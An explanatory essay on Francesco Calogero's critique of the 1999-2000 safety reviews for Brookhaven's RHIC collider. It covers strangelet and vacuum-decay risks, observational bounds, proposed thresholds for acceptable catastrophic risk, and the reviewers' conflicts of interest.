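# Francesco Calogero's critique of the Brookhaven collider safety review, and scientists who judge their own risks

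## The collider, the feared catastrophe and the case for safety

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. From 2000 to 2026 it smashed nuclei of gold and several other elements together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, while engineers were preparing it for its first run, newspapers reported a fear that the collisions might create an object that would consume the Earth. Four physicists reviewed the risk for the laboratory and concluded that the collider was safe. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero read both groups' papers closely. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), he agreed that the danger was tiny but found fault with the way both groups had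 argued that the collider was safe.

Calogero taught theoretical physics at La Sapienza University in Rome and was known for exact solutions to problems about many interacting particles. He also spent much of his life working on nuclear disarmament. *Remembering Francesco Calogero (1935-2026)* (Pugwash, 2026) traces this commitment to the Cuban Missile Crisis. From 1989 to 1997 he was Secretary General of Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists who work to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and he accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. He died on 30 January 2026. He readily admitted that heavy-ion collisions were not his speciality. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, drew his attention to the question of the collider's safety through Pugwash.

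### The machine and the scare

A gold nucleus contains 197 nucleons (79 protons and 118 neutrons). RHIC circulated two beams of these nuclei in opposite directions at 100 GeV per nucleon, about a hundred times the energy in a proton's mass. The physicists wanted to melt protons and neutrons into a quark-gluon plasma, the state of matter, made of the particles inside them, that filled the universe about a microsecond after the Big Bang. They planned about 2×10¹⁰ gold collisions a year, or 2×10¹¹ over ten years. The total matters because it would take only one bad collision to cause the feared catastrophe.

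*Scientific American* ran an article about RHIC in March 1999. Wong writes in *The Safety of Strangelets* that the magazine received many worried letters, and in July it printed one that asked whether the collisions could make miniature black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wrote the reply. He dismissed the black holes but raised another possibility, a hypothetical particle called a strangelet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz recall in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that Wilczek compared it to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.

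On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London picked up the story under the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The laboratory's director, John Marburger, responded the next day with a press release saying there was "no chance" of disaster. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* reported calls, letters and emails from as far away as India and Australia. Marburger also commissioned a review. Wong places this after the newspaper stories, but the *Sunday Times* article already mentioned a committee, so Marburger had probably set it up a little earlier. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) lists the members as Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek.

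The first version of the Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, appeared on 13 October 1999. The CERN theorists' paper followed on 25 October, but the reviewers had seen a draft and discussed it in their report. In December, *Nature* carried a reassuring comment on both papers by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson. After criticism, the reviewers issued a revised version between May and July 2000. RHIC started that summer. Kent's objections date from September 2000, and Calogero wrote his essay once the collider was running.

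Calogero accepted the reviewers' arguments on two of the three dangers they considered, black holes and vacuum decay. On a scale where 1 means that a black hole forms, their most generous estimate for RHIC was 10⁻²². Vacuum decay is the idea that empty space is not in its lowest energy state and that a violent collision could tip it into a lower one, with the change spreading at the speed of light. The reviewers' evidence against this danger came from cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei that travel through space. Iron nuclei alone have collided with one another at RHIC's energy or above about 10⁴⁷ times, in places near enough for the effects to have reached us by now.

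### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

The reviewers spent most of their effort on strangelets, which are small lumps of matter made of up, down and strange quarks. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. The strange quark is heavier and normally decays into the other two. But no two quarks of the same kind can occupy the same state, so when many are packed together, some have to take states of higher energy. Three kinds of quark have more low-energy states to fill than two. The energy saved might outweigh the extra mass of the strange quarks, in which case matter made of all three kinds, known as strange matter, would be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Even then, ordinary nuclei would not have turned into strangelets by now, because changing just one or two quarks raises the energy, and a whole set would have to change at the same moment.

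For such a lump to threaten anyone, strange matter would have to be stable without the pressure inside a neutron star. Pieces small enough for a collision to make would also have to be stable, or at least slow to decay. Busza and colleagues thought stability in bulk unlikely but not impossible. The forces that particles called gluons carry between the quarks in strange matter are repulsive on average, and theorists get a stable lump only by setting a key parameter below its usual range. Small lumps are less stable than large ones because a larger share of their quarks is at the surface, and a surface adds energy, as it does in a water droplet. Searches for strangelets in ordinary material had also found none.

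This is probably the weakest part of the theoretical case. Dar and colleagues wrote that physicists did not understand quark forces well enough to settle the question. Later theory has, if anything, weakened the reviewers' case. In *Color-flavor locked strangelets and their detection*, the Danish physicist Jes Madsen explained that quarks at high density may pair in a way that binds strange matter significantly more tightly, though he still thought colliders were poorly suited to producing it.

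The strangelet would also have to be negatively charged. Nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would repel them, gather a cloud of electrons and remain in the surrounding material like an unusual heavy isotope. Up quarks have a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of the three cancel out. Since strange quarks are heavier, a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make it slightly positive. Stronger gluon forces could increase the share of strange quarks enough to make the total negative, but the same forces push the lump apart. Calogero found this reasoning persuasive, but he thought that theorists might be missing something about how so many particles behave together. The strangelets he had in mind had 300 to 400 nucleon masses, or around a thousand quarks.

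Even a positive strangelet would not be harmless inside the Sun. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that the pressure there would overcome the repulsion. Contaminated pieces of a detector would therefore have to be kept off solar probes.

The reviewers also argued that RHIC was very unlikely to make a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and dense, while collisions between gold nuclei produce a fireball, so the reviewers borrowed the comparison of an ice cube in a furnace. They estimated the probability using a model in which a cluster grows by picking up particles that happen to fly alongside it. Data from an older Brookhaven accelerator suggested that each extra nucleon makes a cluster fifty times rarer, and the reviewers assumed a further factor of five for each strange quark. A strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons and a charge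 of −1 needs 22 strange quarks. At those rates, one would form about once in every 10⁴⁶ collisions, which gives a probability of 2×10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned lifetime.

The reviewers admitted that such an unlikely process is hard to model. But nearly every model they knew predicted fewer strangelets at higher energies, so RHIC should have been less likely to produce them than the accelerators that had already run without incident. In the one model that was an exception, a hot plasma cools by shedding particles from its surface until strange quarks dominate what is left. Measurements at CERN suggested that the plasma in real collisions expands and cools too fast for that.

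Even if a collision did produce a negative strangelet, it would have to emerge at less than about a tenth of the speed of light, or it would probably shatter against other nuclei. It would also have to last at least 10⁻⁷ seconds, long enough to come to rest in the shielding around the detector. A nearby nucleus would then capture it. The strangelet would drop into the lowest orbit, react with the nucleus and absorb several nucleons, releasing energy. The added protons would make it positive until it captured enough electrons to turn negative again and attract another nucleus. A larger strangelet has more quarks available to capture electrons, so growth would be exponential, at least until the heat began to drive the surrounding material away.

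Dar and colleagues estimated that once the growing strangelet reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths it would be larger than an atom, and its charge would make little difference because gravity and thermal motion could keep bringing it matter. It would end up as a ball with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

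The strangelet might also stop growing early, either because it reached a stable, positively charged form or because the energy from each capture broke it apart. The reviewers listed these possibilities but could not show that any would occur, and wrote that they knew of no absolute barrier to rapid growth. Calogero added a case that nobody seemed to have considered, in which the reaction dies out after a nuclear explosion at the laboratory and the rest of the planet survives.

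Madsen (2000), in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged*, showed that strange quarks are scarce near the surface of a lump of strange matter because they are heavy. In lumps of intermediate size, this removes enough negative charge to make the whole lump positive, even if strange matter in bulk is negative. The positive range starts at about 100 nucleons and extends to 10⁷ or 10¹⁸, depending on the assumed strength of the forces. This range is a barrier because a growing strangelet would have to cross all of it. The calculation uses a simplified model of how quarks hold together, and the exact range depends on technical choices, but the surface effect itself looks robust. It is arguably the best single argument against the catastrophe, but it was published in November 2000, some months after RHIC had started.

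### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

With the theory of quarks in this state, both groups looked for similar collisions that had already happened in nature. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and that surface is rich in iron. The reviewers estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place there in five billion years, compared with the 2×10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC. If RHIC were likely to make even one dangerous strangelet (negative, and long-lived enough to stop and start absorbing nuclei), about 10¹⁷ of them should already have formed on the Moon, yet the Moon still exists.

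The Moon is an imperfect guide to RHIC's safety because objects formed in the two kinds of collision can move at very different speeds. At RHIC two nuclei meet with equal and opposite momentum, so an object that forms in the middle of the collision can be almost at rest in the laboratory. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and an object that forms in the middle continues into the ground at close to the speed of light. It would need a great many collisions to slow down and would almost certainly break up first. Dar and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which strangelets form only in the middle. Under that assumption, the Moon's survival is not evidence that RHIC is safe.

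The reviewers called the assumption unphysical. They expected strangelets to emerge at a range of speeds, some slow enough to survive on the Moon. In the revised version, they calculated what the Moon's survival would then imply, allowing for the many strangelets that would still break up. The answer depends heavily on which lunar collisions one accepts as comparable to gold-on-gold collisions at RHIC.

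| Lunar collisions taken as equivalent to RHIC's | Number in five billion years | Upper bound on the probability of a dangerous strangelet at RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10²⁸ | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold and similar nuclei on iron, at that lower energy | 10²³ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2×10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold and similar nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2×10¹⁷ | 1, which is no bound |

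Busza and colleagues preferred the top row because strangelets should, in theory, form more readily at lower energies, and iron seemed to them a reasonable substitute for gold. Kent replied that the closest match, gold on gold, gives no useful bound whatever one assumes about speeds. Calogero gave a physical reason to worry about the substitution. If strangelets are stable only above about 300 nucleon masses, two iron nuclei, with 112 nucleons between them, can never make one, while two gold nuclei, with 394, conceivably could. The CERN theorists, reasoning from lead nuclei and leaving the speed problem aside, found that the Moon's survival limits the risk only to about one in a thousand over five years of running.

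They got round the speed problem by considering cosmic-ray collisions in empty space. Occasionally two cosmic rays of similar energy meet nearly head-on, much as the beams do at RHIC, and a strangelet from such a collision would be slow. It would come to rest in the gas between the stars and end up inside a new star when the gas collapsed. It would then convert the star into strange matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova.

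Dar and colleagues calculated an upper limit on *p*, the probability that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. From the rate of suitable cosmic-ray collisions and the volume of gas that goes into a star, they estimated that an average star would contain 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. A typical galaxy has about 2.5×10¹⁰ stars, and the strangelets have had 10¹⁰ years to accumulate, so they would destroy about 2.5×10¹⁶ × *p* stars per galaxy per year. Astronomers observe no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could destroy additional stars at up to half that rate, or 0.0025 a year, so *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

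At 2×10¹⁰ collisions a year, this gives an upper bound of 2×10⁻⁹ per year, and the theorists wrote that RHIC was therefore safe to run for 500 million years. If strangelets consume stars slowly, without an explosion, the evidence to look for is excess starlight, and on the least favourable assumptions the bound is a hundred times weaker. Calogero was not convinced by the modelling behind the starlight argument. The bound also weakens quickly as energy rises. For ALICE, the heavy-ion experiment then planned at CERN with beams thirty times as energetic, the margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000.

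This argument has its own loophole, the strangelet's lifetime. A strangelet made at RHIC needs to survive only 10⁻⁷ seconds to do harm, but one made in space has to last millions of years before it becomes part of a star. A strangelet with a lifetime between these two would be dangerous on Earth but would not harm stars. Kent and Walter Wagner, who had written the July letter to *Scientific American*, raised the point in correspondence with the reviewers. The reviewers accepted it in the revised version, but noted that 10⁻⁷ seconds was already near the top of their estimated lifetimes for strangelets that decay in this way.

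Kent found further gaps. Strangelets might react harmlessly with hydrogen, which fills the space between the stars, but still grow among the heavier nuclei in a collider's walls. They might also be more fragile than nuclei. The bound varies with the inverse cube of the speed at which strangelets start to break up, so it would be a thousand times weaker if that speed were a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth.

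The two loopholes are different, which helps the reviewers' case. A short lifetime does not weaken the Moon argument, because a strangelet would have as much time to react on the Moon as at RHIC, and speed does not weaken the argument from collisions in space. Both bounds fail only if two unfavourable assumptions hold together, for instance that only the heaviest nuclei make strangelets and that the strangelets then decay within a million years or so. The reviewers rightly thought such combinations contrived, but nobody could rule them out by observation.

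So the reviewers fell back on theory about strangelets, which nobody had ever seen. In the revised version they conceded that, under worst-case assumptions, observation alone sets no fully satisfactory limit on the risk, but held that basic physics excludes the danger anyway. They also rightly pointed out that a flaw in a bound does not make strangelets more likely. Kent did not challenge the theoretical arguments, and Calogero, who was less sure of them than the reviewers were, still trusted the experts' unanimous verdict. By the summer of 2000, though, the case for safety was narrower than it had been in October 1999, when the reviewers offered theory and observation as two separate assurances.

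### What happened at RHIC

*Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, by Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes a search for strangelets at RHIC. The team, which included Sandweiss from the review panel, used instruments on the beam line, 18 metres from the collision point of the STAR detector and behind magnets that bend ordinary charged fragments away. A strangelet has little charge for its mass, so it would fly almost straight through the magnets and deposit a large burst of energy, narrower than the burst from loose neutrons. The team sampled 61 million of the most head-on gold collisions during the 2004 run and found no candidates. For strangelets of about 100 nucleon masses, this result limits production to roughly one in two million such collisions.

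This is weak evidence about the catastrophe. The limit is about twelve orders of magnitude looser than the supernova bound. The instruments also detected particles that fly forward along the beam, whereas in the worst case the dangerous ones emerge nearly at rest.

The collider ran for a quarter of a century without disaster. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) reports that the last collisions, between oxygen nuclei, took place on 6 February 2026, a week after Calogero's death. In the final run, a single detector recorded 40 billion snapshots of gold collisions, twice as many collisions as originally planned for a whole year. The laboratory is now converting the tunnel and one of RHIC's two rings into the Electron-Ion Collider.

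## What a bound on catastrophe shows, and how small is small enough

Whether physicists had good enough grounds for starting RHIC depends on what they could show beforehand, not on the quarter of a century it has since run without disaster. Even if the risk of destroying the Earth had been one in a thousand, the collider would almost certainly have run without disaster, yet hardly anyone would call that risk acceptable. Calogero distinguished the kinds of numbers the physicists had for the risk, and then asked how small such a number ought to be.

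### Bounds and estimates

An upper bound comes from something that has not happened. A factory that tests 300 fuses and finds no faults can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a hundred are faulty. The test gives no reason to think that one in a hundred actually are, and perhaps none are. The bound depends on how many fuses the factory tested, just as the bounds from the Moon and from supernovae depend on how many suitable collisions have already occurred in nature.

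Calogero argued that people should worry if a calculation from theory gives a sizeable probability of disaster. If a bound is too large to reassure anyone, that argument has failed to help, but it would be "quite wrong" to conclude that the risk is large. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, added the rule that a bound is not enough by itself if you would not go ahead knowing that the true probability was exactly equal to it. Such a bound may still form part of a larger case.

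The CERN theorists' most quoted sentence fails this test. They took the reciprocal of their bound of 2×10⁻⁹ a year to get 500 million years of safe running. But if the risk were as high as the bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth within that time would be about 63%. Calogero suggested saying instead that a catastrophe would take at least something like a hundred million years to emerge, though he admitted that this was less soothing.

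The Brookhaven reviewers made a subtler mistake in their first version, where they treated a bound of about one in 10,000 as comfortable. In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at the cause. If RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, some 10,000 of them should have formed on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is so small that no correction seems to matter. But the expected number of lunar strangelets falls in proportion to the risk at RHIC. If that risk were one in 10,000, the Moon would have received one strangelet on average, with a 37% chance of receiving none. So the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk. Scientists often ask for 95% confidence to exclude a risk, which would weaken the reviewers' lunar bounds by a further factor of three.

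One advantage of bounds over theory is that they can cover dangers nobody has modelled. Calogero's example came from a paper he had published with F. Palumbo in 1973. Ordinary protons and neutrons might be able to bind together more tightly than in normal nuclei, in some unfamiliar arrangement, and a violent collision might create a seed of it. He thought this implausible and was not sure what would keep such a reaction going. Arguments about strange quarks don't apply to this danger, but the survival of the Moon and the stars, if it is valid evidence at all, would count against it too.

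### Two kinds of probability

The laws of nature already determine whether dangerous strangelets can exist. When physicists call such strangelets improbable, the probability reflects their incomplete knowledge. If they fully understood quark forces, the probability would be exactly zero or exactly one, just as they now know that no stable nucleus consists only of neutrons.

If strangelets can exist, quantum mechanics makes it random whether a given collision produces one, so even a perfect theory would give a probability above zero. Physicists could in principle calculate that probability and find it negligible. Calogero complained that nobody had done so convincingly, and called the experts' confidence on this point a "hunch".

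Running the collider for ten years is more dangerous than running it for one only if dangerous strangelets exist, in which case every collision adds to the danger. Of the two kinds of uncertainty, only the one about whether they exist can be eliminated by more research, which is why Calogero thought that a proof that they do not exist would be the most convincing reassurance.

### Why the small numbers do not simply multiply

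A catastrophe needs several unlikely things to be true together. Multiplying their probabilities gives a minute figure, but the result is valid only if they are independent. Busza and colleagues reasoned along these lines when they wrote that disaster would require "several independent, robust theoretical arguments to be wrong simultaneously". Calogero doubted that the arguments were independent. All of them depend on how large numbers of quarks behave together, which nobody can reliably calculate. A single unexpected feature of that behaviour could make strangelets stable, give them negative charge and help collisions to produce them.

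To use invented figures, if each of those three steps has a probability of one in a thousand and they are independent, the probability of all three is one in a billion. But if there is a one-in-100,000 chance that physicists misunderstand large groups of quarks so badly that all three steps are in fact likely, the overall probability is close to one in 100,000, about ten thousand times higher. Refining the separate estimates will not bring it down.

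Calogero had also met an eminent colleague who wanted to multiply the theoretical probabilities by the bound from cosmic rays. He answered with the example of a box that holds one black ball and one white ball. In theory, the chance of drawing the black ball is 1/2, and records of past draws show black about half the time. Nobody would multiply the two figures and conclude that the chance is 1/4, because both estimate the same probability. Multiplying gives the chance that two separate things both happen. Likewise, if one argument limits a risk to 10⁻⁶ and another limits it to 10⁻⁸, together they limit it to 10⁻⁸, not 10⁻¹⁴.

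The example is right, but it does not fully answer the colleague. Suppose theorists give a 1% chance that dangerous strangelets exist at all, and the supernova argument limits how often RHIC would make them if they do. Multiplying the supernova bound by 1% is then legitimate, because existence and production are separate steps. (Multiplying again by a theoretical estimate of how rarely collisions make strangelets would repeat the mistake with the balls.) But the bound must hold in the case where dangerous strangelets exist, and so where current theory is badly wrong. Kent warned that any such combined argument would need great care, because the bounds rest on theoretical assumptions that the same error might undermine.

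### Compton's three in a million

Physicists had faced the question of an acceptable risk at least once before. During the Second World War, the atomic bomb's designers considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Arthur Compton, a leader of the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million. The calculated chance was "slightly less", so the project went on. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, but Buck's text has three in one million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

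The number's origin is unclear. The 1946 Los Alamos report on the question argued that a heated region of air would always lose more energy to radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions. It contains no estimate of probability and no basis for deriving one. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In Calogero's terms, physicists had settled a question about the laws of nature, so there was no probability to discuss. Even so, Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, and Kent inferred that Compton really did regard three in a million as about the limit of what was tolerable, at least in a war against the Nazis.

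### Calogero's one in a trillion

Calogero wanted a standard that did not depend on personal intuition, so he compared man-made risks with a natural one. An asteroid more than 10 km across would probably end human life, and astronomers put the chance of such an impact at about one in a hundred million a year. He argued that any man-made risk of total catastrophe should be smaller than that, and that a factor of ten, a hundred, a thousand or perhaps ten thousand should be enough. He chose the strictest factor and said he would probably advise going ahead with a worthwhile project if he had a reliable guarantee that the risk was below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year.

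Most of this figure's strictness comes from the factor of 10,000 rather than from the asteroid, and Calogero gave no argument for choosing that factor over ten or a hundred. He presented it as a suggestion and expected many people to disagree.

The supernova bound, at 2×10⁻⁹ a year, is five times lower than the asteroid risk but 2,000 times higher than one in a trillion. So by Calogero's own standard, observation had not shown RHIC to be safe, even before allowing for short-lived strangelets. His lack of alarm rested on the experts' theoretical verdict, and it bothered him that nobody had turned that verdict into an overall probability. He wondered how much had been spent on assessing the risk, and said he would be puzzled and disturbed if it was less than a few per cent of the cost of the experiment. For a machine that cost many hundreds of millions of dollars, a few per cent would be ten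 million or more.

He meant the standard only for large projects, which need so much money and expertise that they tend to attract careful oversight. Small-scale work, such as some experiments in genetic engineering, worried him more because many people could do it. A limit that is strict for one laboratory is too loose for something anyone can do. If each of six billion people carried out an activity with a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of ending the world, the combined risk would be 0.6% a year. Humanity would then have about an even chance of lasting 115 years and a 5% chance of lasting 500.

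A demand for zero risk would rule out everything. Calogero replied to people who would accept no risk that, under the laws of physics, even a single breath has some nonzero chance of ending the world, though one vastly smaller than any he had been discussing.

### Kent's expected deaths

Kent started from the number of people at risk. Over ten years, the supernova bound is 2×10⁻⁸, comparable to an American's annual chance of being killed by a shark. Most people ignore personal risks that small, but across six billion people the bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. The reviewers' weakest usable lunar bound, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000.

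The multiplication rests on two principles. The first is risk aversion, which holds that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average loss. The second is that killing *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as killing one. Together they imply that a 2×10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been sure to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit below ten. For the risk to count as negligible, expected deaths would have to be well below one, so the probability of catastrophe over the whole experiment would have to be well below 1.6×10⁻¹⁰.

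Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population to test whether it was reassuring enough without help from theory, and the multiplication is sound for that purpose. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd". His objection would be fair if Kent had been forecasting 120 deaths, since the true risk may well be zero, as Kent himself had said.

Kent then looked for a stricter limit in existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people, say five. Killing six billion is about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require the risk of global catastrophe to be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If humanity might otherwise continue for a billion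 years, with about ten billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, its destruction would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those as equal to present lives lowers the limit by another factor of ten million, to 10⁻²² a year.

| Standard | Limit on the risk per year | How the supernova bound compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 10 km asteroid strike | 10⁻⁸ | 5 times lower |
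| Calogero | 10⁻¹² | 2,000 times higher |
| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million times higher |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 20 trillion times higher |

The step from waste policy to 10⁻¹⁵ is weaker than the argument about 120 deaths. The board's limits apply to the people whose homes or habits expose them most, and Kent extends them to the whole planet using his own principle about numbers of deaths. The gap between Kent and Calogero is also narrower than it appears in the table. Ten years at Calogero's limit would mean 0.06 expected deaths among six billion people, which arguably meets Kent's test for a negligible risk.

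They differed more over the asteroid comparison. Kent could not see why one distressing risk should excuse adding another that people could easily avoid. He noted that almost everyone alive will die of something within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that the extra deaths would go unnoticed. The asteroid risk was also partly avoidable, since scientists were already studying ways to deal with asteroids. He conceded that many thoughtful people found the comparison reasonable. Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed versions of it as a possible defence of their bounds.

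Critics also told Kent that he had counted the possible harm from RHIC and left out the benefits, and he partly agreed. RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. This could justify a looser limit than his, although unforeseen discoveries can also do harm. It does not weaken the argument about 120 deaths, because anyone who would refuse to run RHIC if it would kill 120 people has already taken its benefits into account. Defending RHIC this way would also mean conceding that the risk might not be negligible and arguing that it was worth taking, which nobody had done.

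Others objected that such strict limits would halt science. Kent thought it was too early to tell. At RHIC, more theoretical work and a cautious first round of experiments could probably have tightened the bounds a great deal, though with some delay.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

At least one figure in the Brookhaven review, the 2×10⁻³⁵ from the model of how clusters form, is small enough to meet any of these standards, but it is only as reliable as the model. Kent argued in his other paper of 2000 that anyone who states a very small bound must be at least as confident in every assumption behind it, and that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake.

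Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. When an estimate is already close to zero, allowing for errors can raise it far more than lower it.

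One in a thousand is a fair guess. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical research papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The CERN theorists' paper takes about 30 steps to reach its bound. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the paper's bound of 2×10⁻⁹.

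The weak point of the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. It could be extremely small, since a mistake in the supernova calculation, for instance, would not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. So the formula shows how hard Calogero's "reliable guarantee" is to obtain, but not that RHIC was dangerous. If an argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, meeting his limit of one in a trillion requires the risk to be below one in a billion a year even when the argument fails, and some other argument has to establish that.

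RHIC's safety case contained a flaw that its reviewers had missed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The problem is most serious for vacuum decay, the danger that Calogero had considered settled, because it would leave nobody to observe it, whereas a star destroyed in another galaxy would still be visible. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect using data on when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year. That matches Calogero's limit, but their figure depends on their model of planet formation and on parts of the Brookhaven analysis.

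Independent arguments help because they are unlikely to fail together. We can legitimately multiply the chances that each is flawed to get the chance that all of them are. Ord and colleagues cite as a good example a 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of whether the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's later and more powerful collider than RHIC, could make dangerous black holes. Several different theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

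## Candour, conflict of interest and who should judge

A flaw in a safety argument is less likely to be found if the people who write and check it all hope for the same answer. Calogero devoted much of the second half of his essay to this problem. He accepted that the physicists who wrote the RHIC papers were competent and had acted in good faith, but he thought an "excessive awareness" of public relations had occasionally tainted their work, at the expense of candour if not of objectivity. He was harsher on Glashow and Wilson's comment in *Nature*, and suggested that its main purpose might have been to avoid alarming people.

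In private, too, most of the colleagues he consulted seemed to him to care more about how the public would receive a statement than about presenting the facts completely, though he stressed that this was his subjective judgement. Some particle physicists dismissed the matter with jokes. A few of them also insisted that biologists who manipulate genes needed outside oversight, because the dangers in biology were real.

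Calogero raised conflict of interest only as a general principle, that the people who assess a dangerous experiment should, as far as possible, have no stake in it. He did not accuse any of the four reviewers of having a stake, but others did. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, cites the American judge Richard Posner, who noted that each reviewer either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. The CERN theorists also had an interest, since their laboratory was planning similar collisions and a delay at Brookhaven could have led to one at CERN.

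Jaffe, one of the reviewers, supplied some evidence for the public-relations charge. In August 1999, two months before the report appeared, he told MIT's student newspaper that a laboratory director faced with an "absurd safety question" can either ignore it or treat it as a normal scientific problem. He said Marburger had felt that ignoring it would do too much damage to the laboratory's reputation. That was Marburger's reason for commissioning the review, and the reviewers may have had better reasons for their verdict. But Jaffe seems to have decided that the question was absurd before the panel had finished its work.

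### What the reviewers changed

The two versions of the Brookhaven review offer a firmer test, because the reviewers dropped reassurances they could not defend. In the last sentence of the first version, Busza and colleagues claimed to demonstrate that cosmic-ray collisions gave "ample reassurance" against a catastrophe. Calogero found this claim "rather peremptory", and they later removed it. They also made two more specific claims about this evidence, both plainly wrong. They thought that some of the weaker lunar limits left "a comfortable margin of error", and they placed the supernova bound a factor of 10⁸ below the value "required for the safety of RHIC". But 10⁸ times that bound is 0.2 dangerous strangelets a year, so a collider that only just met this requirement would make one about every five years.

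| Subject | First version (October 1999) | Revised version (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from cosmic rays | "Ample reassurance" | Not central to the case for safety |
| Lunar limit from iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000, described as comfortable | 1 in 100,000, with no comment on whether that is enough |
| Supernova bound | Far below the value "required" for safety | Fails if strangelets are short-lived |
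| Acceptable risk | Implied by the remarks above | The reviewers decline to set one |
| Reason to delay RHIC | None | None |

The reviewers remained just as sure of their conclusion and gave up only the claim that observation alone was enough. Their introduction credits the problem of short-lived strangelets only to "others", and Calogero had to work out from the reference list that these were Wagner and Kent.

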